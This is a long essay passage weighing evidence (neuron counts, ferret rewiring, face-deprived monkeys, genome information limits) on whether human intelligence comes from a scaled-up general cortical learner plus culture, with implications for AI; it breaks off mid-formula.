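The premise about cortex is that people have the same kind of brain as other primates, but more of it. If that is right, evolution needed no major invention to get from an ape's mind to a human one, and engineers may not need one to turn a weak learner into a strong one.

### Counting the neurons

For decades, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes asking senior colleagues about the figure in 2007. Most thought it was settled, but none could name an original source.

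She and her colleague Roberto Lent had developed a quicker way to count, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers cut a brain into regions and grind each one up in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. They shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and scale the count up to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so the total is also the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron, then shows what fraction of the cells were neurons.

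With this method, Azevedo (2009) and others in Herculano-Houzel's group estimated that adult men have about 86 billion neurons on average. Around 69 billion of these are in the cerebellum. The cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but has only 16 billion neurons, or 19 per cent of the total.

The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, objects that the figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains. With so few, the true average for men could plausibly be from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later counted the neurons of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap between the two samples.

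This uncertainty matters less when we compare species. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, so even a human count of 61 billion would be nearly twice the gorilla's.

### Brain size and neuron number

Many scientists used to explain human intelligence by the size of the brain relative to the body. The encephalization quotient is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. Humans score between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal. But gorillas do better on cognitive tests than capuchin monkeys, which have much higher quotients. Among non-human primates, absolute brain size predicts performance better than the quotient does.

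Plain size fails in other comparisons, though. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, as *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) points out, and few people would expect them to be equally clever. Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. Within each group of mammals, brain mass M rises with the number of neurons N roughly as

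M ∝ Nᵃ

She found that a is about 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. The difference arises because the average neuron, including its fibres, gets larger as rodent brains gain neurons, but hardly changes in primates.

The capybara, a rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams but has 3.7 billion. The capuchin also has about four times as many neurons in its cortex, and its behaviour is much more varied and flexible. If a rodent's brain were scaled up to 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, it would weigh 35 kilograms, almost four times as much as the heaviest brain of any living animal.

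Herculano-Houzel derived the primate rule without human data, so she could test it on people. It predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, close to the 86 billion in the men's brains. It fits the women's brains less well. They averaged 1,291 grams, for which the rule predicts about 80 billion neurons. The rule also predicts too many neurons for the cortex, 25 billion against an actual 16 billion. The actual count is about a third lower than predicted, though she calls it slightly below expectation.

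People still have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas or orangutans, which come next among the primates. They also have more neurons in the cerebellum, because people, like most of the mammals counted, have about four neurons there for every one in the cortex. The counts were made by grinding up brains, which destroys the wiring, so two brains could match in every count and still contain different circuits.

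### Elephants, whales and birds

If the number of cortical neurons largely determines how intelligent a species is, animals with bigger brains than ours should have fewer cortical neurons than we do. The elephant fits this prediction. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number, but only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. The cerebellum had 97.5 per cent of the total. They suggest that the elephant's special senses and movements may account for this, and controlling the trunk is an obvious candidate.

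Whales are harder to explain. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They estimated that this species has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex. That is almost twice the number that similar methods give for people. They concluded that the number of neurons cannot explain why people are more intelligent than whales.

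Mortensen and colleagues used stereology, which leaves the tissue intact. They took small samples at regular intervals, counted about 200 neurons per animal inside tiny boxes of known volume, and multiplied the density by the volume of the whole neocortex to estimate the total.

The two methods usually agree, but they disagree badly on whales. An earlier study using stereology estimated that the northern minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, ground up the entire right half of one minke's brain, with the cortex divided into 148 blocks, and doubled their count to get 3.2 billion. That is close to what they would expect for a hoofed mammal with a cortex of that size, and hoofed mammals are whales' nearest relatives on land. The same rule for hoofed mammals predicts only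 about 3 billion for the pilot whale.

Random sampling error cannot explain differences this large. Counting 200 neurons gives a random error of about 7 per cent, and Mortensen and colleagues put their overall error at 8 per cent. One of the methods must have a systematic error. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers sampled too little of a very large and uneven cortex. Alternatively, the antibody may miss some whale neurons, since Goriely notes that not every type of neuron makes NeuN.

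The lower count is probably more accurate, because it covers all of the tissue and fits the data from the whale's relatives. But it comes from half of one brain, in a different species from the pilot whale. It also comes from a group whose theory the higher counts would have refuted.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in cortex | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 0.3 billion | Fractionator |
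| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 1.1 billion | Fractionator |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | Fractionator |
| African elephant | about three times human | 5.6 billion | Fractionator |
| Human | 1,508 g | 16 billion | Fractionator |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | 37.2 billion (neocortex) | Stereology |

Neuron number explains birds' abilities better than brain size does. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues place the minke whale on a par in neuron number with macaws, large parrots whose brains weigh about 20 grams. Crows and their relatives also have small, densely packed brains. Cantlon and Piantadosi report in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that these birds did at least as well as macaques on a test of nested sequences, and could learn to match pairs by whether the items in them were the same or different. Birds have no layered cortex,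 so such abilities do not seem to depend on the mammalian layout. Dense packing may also help by shortening the distance signals travel.

If the pilot whale figure is right, having many cortical neurons cannot be enough for human-like intelligence. It could still be necessary, along with hands, language or some feature of the brain's wiring.

### One general gain or a special faculty

Many psychologists have looked for a single new faculty that sets people apart, such as an understanding of other minds or a grammar that can put one phrase inside another. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi point out that people also outperform other primates at remembering objects, holding sequences in mind and simple learning, which a special faculty for grammar would not explain. They propose that human evolution mainly increased information capacity, which is how much information the mind's systems can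 store and pass to one another per unit of time.

From this, they predict that other species will have some success at tasks thought to be uniquely human, that those species will do worse than humans on basic measures of memory and learning, and that fairly small differences in capacity will produce abilities that look new in kind.

There is good evidence that other primates partly succeed at some tasks humans can do. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned to open a puzzle box in one or two stages by watching others, but only children aged three and four learned a three-stage solution. In another, researchers taught sequences of symbols to macaques, American children, and adults from the United States and an indigenous Amazonian group. All the human groups tended to treat new sequences as nested, with one pair inside another. Children with better working memory did so more often,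 and the macaques did so only after extra training.

Analogies show how a difference in quantity could look like a difference in kind. Seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse means comparing two relations among four things. Suppose one animal can keep three things in mind at once and another can keep four. The first will fail and the second may succeed, so the extra place in memory will look like a new ability. A symbol can help in the same way as extra memory, because it stands for a whole relation. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do much better at comparing relations.

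Partial success by apes doesn't rule out a special human adaptation, since evolution usually builds new abilities out of older ones. Researchers can also attribute almost any failure to limited capacity, unless they measure an animal's capacity separately from the task it failed. Cantlon and Piantadosi do cite separate tests of memory and learning, but a test designed for people may be hard for a monkey for reasons other than capacity.

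Their biological explanation is that humans have greater capacity because neurons are more densely packed in the human cortex. But Herculano-Houzel found that neuron density does not change systematically with brain size in primates, and the human cortex has fewer neurons than its size predicts. The explanation would be more plausible if it relied on the total number of neurons.

### Human genes and enlarged areas

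Humans have several genes with no working counterpart in chimpanzees. ARHGAP11B and the NOTCH2NL genes increase the number of progenitor cells, which divide to produce the neurons of the cortex. When researchers added ARHGAP11B to marmoset fetuses, the animals developed a larger neocortex. SRGAP2C slows the development of synapses and lets neurons form more of them.

Changes in when existing genes are active may matter as much. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* notes that a human pregnancy lasts about three weeks longer than a chimpanzee's, and suggests that human progenitor cells go through more rounds of division. If every progenitor divides in two, one extra round doubles the number of cells, so going from the chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons to the human's 86 billion would take fewer than two doublings.

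The best-understood human genes mostly support the idea that the human brain is a larger version of an older design. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that there is no comparable genetic evidence for a circuit dedicated to language or to understanding other minds, though they accept that species may differ in circuits for general learning and motivation. The absence of such evidence only weakly counts against a language circuit, because nobody can yet predict from a genome which circuits it will produce.

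Anatomy provides better evidence that the human brain is not just a larger version of a common design. A bundle of fibres that connects language areas in the frontal and temporal lobes reaches much further into the temporal lobe in people than in chimpanzees. Association areas, which combine information from different senses and support planning, also seem to take up a larger share of the cortex in people. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in people, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and about 10 per cent in small primates.

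These percentages come from the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, and more recent researchers disagree about them. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reported that Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons instead of measuring area and found no relative expansion of the prefrontal cortex in people. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that it expanded, but think this was part of a trend that began in an ancestor we share with other apes.

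Even if people have unusually large association areas, this would not be much of an obstacle for AI. These areas contribute to many kinds of thinking, so enlarging them changes the proportions of a general learner, and engineers can experiment with proportions. The long-range fibre bundle that language depends on would matter more if training could not produce its equivalent. However, chimpanzees have a smaller version of this bundle, which suggests that it was not wholly new in humans.

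### Why other lineages did not scale

If adding neurons is so useful, why did only one lineage add so many? Carl Shulman's general answer was that brains and childhoods have large drawbacks. In his interview with Patel, he illustrated the risk of a long childhood with a small animal that has an even chance of dying every three months. Half of these animals reach three months, but only (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, reach 30 months.

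An animal that extends its childhood from three months to 30 months therefore has 1/512 of its previous chance of growing up. To make up for this, what it learns would have to make it 512 times as successful at reproducing. But if a large animal with few enemies has a 2 per cent chance of dying each year, 74 per cent of its young will survive a childhood of 15 years.

A computer in training faces no such disadvantage. Shulman goes further, citing research on how developers should divide computing power between a larger network and more data. He says that the results, applied to a brain of human size, imply that many millions of years of education would be ideal. The estimate assumes that brains learn from data at about the same rate as artificial networks, though he acknowledges that brains are more efficient. But he may well be right that early death keeps most animals from learning as much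 as their brains could hold.

The argument about childhood cannot explain elephants or whales, which live for decades. Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, discussed in writing whether brain size alone could account for human abilities. Shulman suggested that intelligence is less useful to an animal that has no hands or that eats grass or plankton, and he guessed that the benefit might be four to ten times smaller for elephants and orcas than for people.

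However, a big body also reduces the share of an animal's energy that a given brain uses. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and energy use rises roughly with mass to the power 3/4, so an elephant uses about 16 times as much energy. The same brain would therefore take about one sixteenth as large a share of an elephant's energy as of a person's. On these rough numbers, greater intelligence should still have been worth the energy for an elephant. Shulman told Yudkowsky that the evolutionary explanations were "still not fully satisfying" to him.

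Herculano-Houzel's scaling rules may supply part of what is missing. In rodents, the mass of the cortex rises with its number of neurons to the power 1.74. If elephants followed that rule, increasing their 5.6 billion cortical neurons to the human 16 billion would make the cortex about six times as heavy. In primates, cortical mass rises nearly in proportion to the number of neurons, but the extra neurons still need energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that energy limits brain growth in other primates and that our ancestors overcame this limit. Fire, which makes food easier to digest, probably helped.

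This explanation is plausible but too incomplete to rule out a rare and difficult change in the brain's wiring. It does show that, even if no such change is necessary, a species could fail to develop human-like intelligence because the intermediate steps gave it no net benefit.

### Brain size among living people

People with larger brains tend to be slightly more intelligent, as we might expect if extra neurons make a species more intelligent. Shulman told Patel that large brain-scan studies find a correlation of about 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability. This means that brain size accounts for only 6 to 9 per cent of the variation in ability. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Shulman gave a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the tests of ability, and a genetic correlation of 0.24.

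Some of the association may not be causal. Herculano-Houzel cites a study that found no significant correlation within families, where siblings share much of their background.

A weak correlation among people is compatible with a strong one across species, because correlations depend on how much the things being compared vary. Brain size has a standard deviation of only about 10 per cent among people, whereas a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Suppose that the correlation among people is 0.25. If brain size varied ten times as much, with the same average effect on ability and the same amount of variation from other causes, the correlation would be

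2.5 / √(2.5² + 0.94) ≈ 0.93

The 0.94 is the share of the original variation that brain size does not explain. This calculation does not show that brain size has the same effect across species as among people. Herculano-Houzel warns against assuming that it does, partly because a larger brain may not contain more neurons within a species. Her early data on rats showed no relationship between brain size and number of neurons. Among the five women whose data Goriely examined, the one with the second-lightest brain had the most neurons.

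Shulman estimated that doubling a person's brain size would raise cognitive ability by about two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. He used this figure to argue that larger brains have not clearly been a net benefit in recent human evolution. The figure is much less useful for predicting what a brain twice as large could do, because the studies included no one with a brain that size.

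## How much of the brain's wiring is learned?

The premise about cortex also requires that learning does most of the wiring, so neuron counts alone can't settle it. If genes laid down a separate circuit for each skill, a larger cortex would mostly mean more inborn circuits.

### One circuit, repeated

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued in *An organizing principle for cerebral function* (1978) that the neocortex repeats one basic circuit. In the 1950s he had recorded from neurons in the cortex of cats and found that those in a narrow vertical column respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. Slices of neocortex from areas for sight, hearing and movement also look broadly alike under a microscope. Mountcastle proposed that every column carries out the same operation on whatever signals reach it, and that an area is visual because its input comes from the eyes.

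Byrnes thinks this idea, known as cortical uniformity, is basically right, but he acknowledges that it needs some qualification. Some parts of the cortex have three layers and others have six or more. The shapes of the neurons also vary from place to place, and a map published in 2016 distinguishes 180 areas. Byrnes compares these differences to the settings that engineers adjust on a single learning algorithm. He points out that three-layered cortex gradually changes into six-layered cortex, with working tissue at every stage. An engineer can similarly shrink part of a neural network a little at a time and the network will still learn, whereas nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles by small steps and have a useful program at each step.

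This is suggestive, but structures built from the same parts can do very different jobs. Memory chips and processors, for example, are both made of transistors. A better test is to change the signals a piece of cortex receives. If Mountcastle was right, its function should change too.

### Ferrets with rewired brains

Signals from the eyes normally reach the visual cortex through a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex through a different relay. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory relay. The auditory cortex then received visual signals while it was still developing.

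In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues reported that the rewired area contained a map of the retina. This is a large change, because the area's usual map of sound frequency is one-dimensional and a map of the retina is two-dimensional. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur described groups of cells that respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, a typical feature of visual cortex.

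These recordings don't show whether the animals used the area to see. von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested this by rewiring only one side of the brain. The researchers trained ferrets to go left when a light appeared to the normal side of the brain and right when they heard a sound. They then showed a light to the rewired side. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, an animal that experienced this light as a noise would go right. The ferrets went left. They could still detect such lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, but mostly could not after the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

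Cannell and others treat the ferrets as some of the best evidence for a universal learner. Makin and Krakauer (2023) disagree in *Against cortical reorganisation*. They argue that a brain area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it never performs in a normal animal, and thereby changes behaviour. The rewired cortex did receive new input, and its map of line angles looks like a new computation. But the ferrets only had to notice a light, and auditory cortex already detects signals in sound. Nobody showed that the animals used the map for anything. Makin and Krakauer also note that von Melchner and colleagues offered a similar explanation themselves, suggesting that primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

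The rewiring also had limits. In *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found that the new input changed the connections between the two halves of the brain but not those from the thalamus to the cortex.

Makin and Krakauer's reply is weaker than it first appears as an objection to cortical uniformity. If auditory cortex can handle vision because it was already running a similar operation, then the two areas share something like a common circuit, which is what Mountcastle proposed. Their argument counts against the stronger claim that any patch of cortex can do any job. They point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure. The ferret results therefore support uniformity among sensory areas but provide little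 evidence about the areas that people use for planning or language.

### Blind people and deaf cats

Blindness from birth deprives the visual cortex of its usual input. The area still becomes active when blind people read Braille or listen to complex sounds. Some studies also report activity during tasks that involve language, numbers or memory. To test whether this activity matters, researchers have briefly disrupted the area with magnetic pulses. Pulses over the visual cortex doubled blind people's Braille reading errors, compared with pulses into the air. In another study, similar pulses impaired blind people's processing of word meanings. If the primary visual cortex can really learn language, that would be some of the strongest evidence for general-purpose learning.

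Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex can take on a new function in blind people. The visual cortex of sighted people may also receive weak signals from touch and hearing, and blindness may simply amplify them. Magnetic pulses disrupted blind people's Braille reading more when aimed at the visual cortex than at the touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex only helps with touch. But the pulses also affect areas beyond their target. Later research found most of the effects in higher visual areas, several of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch also activate an area that normally responds to printed words.

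The function of these higher areas seems to change less than the sense that supplies them. One area that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responds in blind people when they recognise hands by touch. Some children born with dense cataracts have gained sight as late as age 12, after surgeons removed the cataracts. They could see something immediately and experienced visual illusions as other people do. This would be surprising if their visual cortex had taken on another function, although some light may have passed through the cataracts before surgery.

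Experiments on deaf cats separate the areas more clearly, because researchers can temporarily switch off a small patch of cortex by cooling it. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at noticing movement and at locating things at the far edge of their vision. When researchers cooled areas of the auditory cortex that normally help to locate sounds, the deaf cats performed only as well as hearing cats. So these areas could also help to locate things by sight. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, the first stage of hearing, had no effect on the deaf cats' vision, so it had not become a first stage of visual processing. Each experiment used only three deaf cats.

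Makin and Krakauer define reorganisation more strictly than the premise about cortex requires. The premise is only that one learning procedure produces different skills from different experience. An area that learns to recognise hands by sight in one person and by touch in another is modest evidence for this, even if its function in both is to recognise hands. But the evidence is hard to reconcile with Cannell's view if he means that the initial layout hardly limits what each area can become.

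Strokes in babies are also evidence of these limits. Most children who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities. Some develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain by using the matching areas on the right, but Makin and Krakauer note that those areas already take some part in language in healthy people. If any healthy patch could replace any damaged one, babies should recover much better than they do. However, a large stroke can also destroy the fibres a replacement area would need, so poor recovery doesn't prove that the surviving cortex couldn't learn.

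### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Face recognition is a good test case for inborn circuits. Faces matter a great deal to primates, and both people and macaques have patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. These patches are in much the same place in every member of a species.

For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques whose carers always wore welders' masks. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, although the three could hear and smell them. The carers played with the three every day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogate mothers, so that they had company and things to look at but saw no faces. The researchers then scanned the three monkeys' brains repeatedly and compared them with the brains of four monkeys that had grown up normally.

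By 200 days of age, all the normal monkeys had clear face patches. The three without experience of faces had weak and inconsistent responses to them, or none. Yet they had developed areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and the area that responded to hands was larger, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202 in the normal monkeys. So the deprivation had not simply damaged their vision.

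Three animals is a small sample, but the difference appeared in scan after scan. The monkeys could still have been born with face patches and lost them through disuse. However, in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) followed normal macaques from one month old and found that the patches emerge gradually over the first year, which makes it more likely that experience creates them.

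The main evidence on the other side also comes from monkeys. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for six months to two years. When he showed them photographs afterwards, they preferred faces to other things and could tell individual faces apart, whether the faces were human or monkey. He then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. Soon afterwards they were good at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen but had marked difficulty with the other kind. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher cited face-deprived monkeys and the abilities of newborn babies as evidence against the traditional view that people learn to recognize faces slowly through experience.

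Part of this conflict may be only apparent, since an animal may be able to tell faces apart without a special brain area for them. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial network on images without faces. It could still classify and distinguish faces without a significant loss of accuracy, presumably because what it had learned about other objects also helped with faces. A monkey could do the same, but the comparison is imperfect because the network also formed a group of units that responded mainly to faces, though less selectively than usual, while the monkeys formed no comparable patch.

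The monkeys' preferences are harder to reconcile. Sugita's monkeys preferred faces, but those studied by Arcaro and colleagues looked mostly at hands. The two groups differed in their upbringing and their tests, and nobody has established which difference explains the conflicting results. If Sugita is right, monkeys are born with some attraction to faces, but this could be true without an inborn face circuit in the cortex. On Byrnes's two-part picture, a simple detector in the brainstem could direct a baby's eyes towards faces, and the cortex would then learn from what the baby looks at.

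### Why every brain has nearly the same layout

The brain's specialised areas appear in the same places in nearly everyone, which is puzzling if learning creates them. Makin and Krakauer stress that people with very different lives have very similar brains, and that the brain's map of the body is largely settled by birth. The simplest explanation is that genes determine what each area will do.

*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) offers another explanation, in which genes provide maps and experience then fills them in. Before birth, chemical gradients across the developing cortex determine where the areas for vision, hearing and movement will lie. Other gradients guide incoming fibres so that neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain, and waves of spontaneous activity refine these connections. Each map then passes signals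 to the next. A newborn macaque already has such maps throughout its visual system, months before it has a face patch.

The maps come with certain preferences. Neurons for the centre of the visual field cover small regions, so they respond best to short and curved lines. Neurons for the edge cover larger regions and respond best to long, straight lines. Monkeys tend to look directly at faces, which are full of curves, so faces repeatedly activate the parts of the map that represent the centre. Scenes extend to the edge of the field and contain many long, straight lines. With enough experience, different parts of the map therefore come to specialise in faces and scenes, and these parts are in much the same places in every monkey.

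Reading is the best evidence that a brain area can appear in a consistent location without its function being inborn. People who can read have an area for text, usually in the same place, and people who cannot read lack it. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so evolution is very unlikely to have produced a dedicated reading circuit. Arcaro and Livingstone also cite a study of people who played Pokémon intensively as children and developed regions that respond to its characters.

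Where people look cannot explain a finding in people who were born blind. When they hear sounds associated with different kinds of object, activity in one of their higher visual areas resembles the pattern that pictures of those objects produce in sighted people. The most plausible remaining explanation is that each area has inborn long-range connections, for example to areas that control the hands, and that these connections influence what it learns. Genes would then make a real contribution, although a rough plan of which areas connect to which is much simpler than a finished skill.

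### Activity before any experience

Some structure appears in brain tissue that has never received a signal from the senses. A brain organoid, a small piece of tissue grown from stem cells, has no eyes, ears or body. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of human organoids on chips with thousands of electrodes and recorded individual neurons. The neurons fired together in bursts lasting several hundred milliseconds. In eight organoids, an average of 28 per cent of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst. These neurons tended to fire in the same order each time, while the others varied much more.

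The researchers found similar sequences in mouse organoids and in slices of newborn mouse brain, but not in cortical neurons that had been separated and left to reconnect in a flat dish. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how brain tissue assembles itself in three dimensions. In the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, van der Molen and colleagues concluded that a "preconfigured architecture" constrains the sequences and that experience does not create them.

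UC Santa Cruz's press office went further in *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), claiming in the headline that these are instructions for understanding the world. The experiment does not show this, because a repeating order of firing carries no information about faces, grammar or solid objects, and the researchers did not test whether the organoids could use it. Cannell and Byrnes can accept the findings without much difficulty, since both accept that genes provide an initial architecture.

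One version of the idea would require a larger change to their view. The preprint cites research on the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. In mice about three weeks old, the hippocampus produces sequences of activity similar to those it will later use when the animal runs along a track, and further experience that week does not improve them. Learning a new place may therefore sometimes involve matching it to an existing pattern instead of building one from nothing. But a stock of patterns that can represent any place is still general-purpose, and engineers might be able to generate one at random.

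### What fits in a genome

Arithmetic limits how much wiring genes can specify. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits in all, or less than one gigabyte. An adult brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses. To name the neuron at the receiving end of a synapse, a list would have to pick one neuron out of 86 billion, which takes

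log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits

The complete list would therefore need 10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 580,000 times as many as the genome has. If the genome contained nothing else, it could store the targets of about 170 million synapses, or one synapse for every 500 neurons. Even if each neuron could connect only to its 10,000 nearest neighbours, which would shorten an address to about 13 bits, the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long.

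So genes cannot contain a synapse-by-synapse wiring diagram. But learning need not determine everything else, because a short rule can describe a great many connections. The rule "connect each point on this map to the same point on the next one" applies equally well to a thousand fibres or a billion. Genes could also hold some specific inborn knowledge. A crude picture of a face, 100 pixels by 100 with 8 bits for each pixel, takes 80,000 bits, which is less than one part in 75,000 of the genome. The genome is too small only for inborn wiring that is both extensive and irregular, such as the wiring needed to store an adult's vocabulary or knowledge of a city.

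Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". He, Shuvaev, Lachi and Koulakov tested his idea of compressed wiring rules on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network as the genome of a larger one. The small network receives labels for two units in the large network and calculates the weight of the connection between them. It has far fewer parameters than the large network has connections, so it can't store each weight separately and has to encode rules that generate the weights.

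The researchers compressed several standard networks by a factor of hundreds or more. Before receiving any training of their own, the networks that the rules produced could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, they also learned related tasks faster. This is good evidence that a small genome could carry a substantial skill, as Zador had argued about spiders and foals. But the researchers obtained the rules by training networks on those tasks, without having to work them out themselves. If inborn wiring of this kind proves necessary, engineers may be able to find it by the same automatic methods.

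Byrnes thinks some of the brain's wiring is random at birth. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. He doubts that a genome could specify exactly which nearby signals each cell receives. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells, which supports his view. If the mixing is random, the cells that receive the output can't use it until they have learned what it means. This is a better argument for learning from scratch than the size of the genome, but it applies more clearly to the cerebellum than to the cortex.

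### Are human brains more plastic than chimpanzees'?

People might differ from chimpanzees in how much of their brain's wiring comes from experience, as well as in the number of neurons. In *Relaxed genetic control of cortical organization in human brains compared with chimpanzees* (2015), Gómez-Robles and colleagues compared brain scans of more than 200 people and more than 200 chimpanzees with known family relationships. If genes strongly influence a feature, close relatives should resemble each other in it. Brain size was highly heritable in both species. The arrangement of the folds in the cortex was also highly heritable in chimpanzees, but much less so in people, especially in the association areas. The researchers concluded that the human cortex is more open to influence from the environment than the chimpanzee cortex.

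This fits the premise about cortex well, but heritability is a slippery measure. It is the share of the variation in a group that comes from genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variation / (genetic variation + environmental variation)

One species can show higher heritability than another without being less plastic. Suppose genes and environment contribute equally to the variation among people, which gives a heritability of 50 per cent. If chimpanzees had the same genetic variation and responded to their surroundings in the same way, but the more uniform conditions of captivity halved the variation due to environment, their heritability would be 67 per cent. Folds are also a very indirect measure of wiring, because two brains with identical folds could have quite different synapses.

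More direct evidence would come from synapses. MindBlog's *Are human-specific plastic cortical synaptic connections what makes us human?* (2017) describes a study by Szegedi and colleagues of living tissue from brain surgery patients. They found unusually strong connections between two types of cortical neuron. These connections changed readily with activity, and the researchers considered them specific to humans. Without similar tissue from chimpanzees, it is hard to tell whether the connections appeared after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. If they did, human brains would have better learning machinery as well as more of it, and the claim that they are mainly larger versions of a common design would need some revision.

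### When did a general learner evolve?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, asked Cannell when the universal learning machine is supposed to have appeared. It might have come with the first vertebrates, with social primates, or with the first humans whose brains were much larger than an ape's. Bumblebees have about a million neurons and can learn from rewards, but presumably nobody would call them universal learners. Miller wanted to know where the threshold lies between a bee and a person.

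Cannell replied that there isn't one. He thinks the basic arrangement of brainstem, basal ganglia, thalamus and cortex, or its equivalent in other vertebrates, is at least 500 million years old. The balance between what an animal learns and what it inherits has changed, and he thinks this depends on the animal's brain size multiplied by its lifespan. This is a reasonable answer, and it fits the gradual transition from three-layered to six-layered cortex. But it makes the theory harder to test, because if animals can rely on learning to any degree, the theory is compatible with almost any amount of instinct in other animals.

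On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed an alternative that doesn't require a universal learner. He compared the brain to a bacterium, which makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment, so it can combine them in new ways when conditions change. A brain might likewise contain a very large set of specialised tools and some simple methods for finding useful combinations. Hanson thinks this would explain why people use less of the brain for a task as they get better at it, and why they can often work around an injury. In his account, our ancestors eventually had enough tools, or good enough ones, to copy each other reliably, and later advances came from culture. If he is right, AI researchers will have to collect a large number of tools, and progress will probably be gradual.

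The ferret results are hard for Hanson's view to explain, because a tool that evolution had refined for analysing sound should not have formed a map of the retina. He could reply that the tools in the sensory areas are fairly general, but the more general they are, the less his toolbox differs from Cannell's learner with different settings in different places.

Cannell's own measure suggests that general learning leaves much of the human advantage over chimpanzees unexplained. People have about three times as many neurons and take perhaps one and a half times as long to grow up, which would put them ahead by a factor of only four or five. The gap between the two species' achievements looks much larger, and on this argument most of the remainder has to come from culture.

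## How much of human ability comes from culture?

If culture explains the rest of the gap, it must turn a modest difference between one person and one chimpanzee into an enormous difference between their societies. Simple models show how that could happen. Comparisons of apes with children, and of people with more or less of their society's knowledge, give some idea of whether it did.

### How knowledge accumulates

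Suppose the members of a group know K techniques between them. In each generation they add a fraction g to this stock by improving or combining techniques, and they lose a fraction l because nobody learns some of them properly. The stock changes by

ΔK = (g − l) × K

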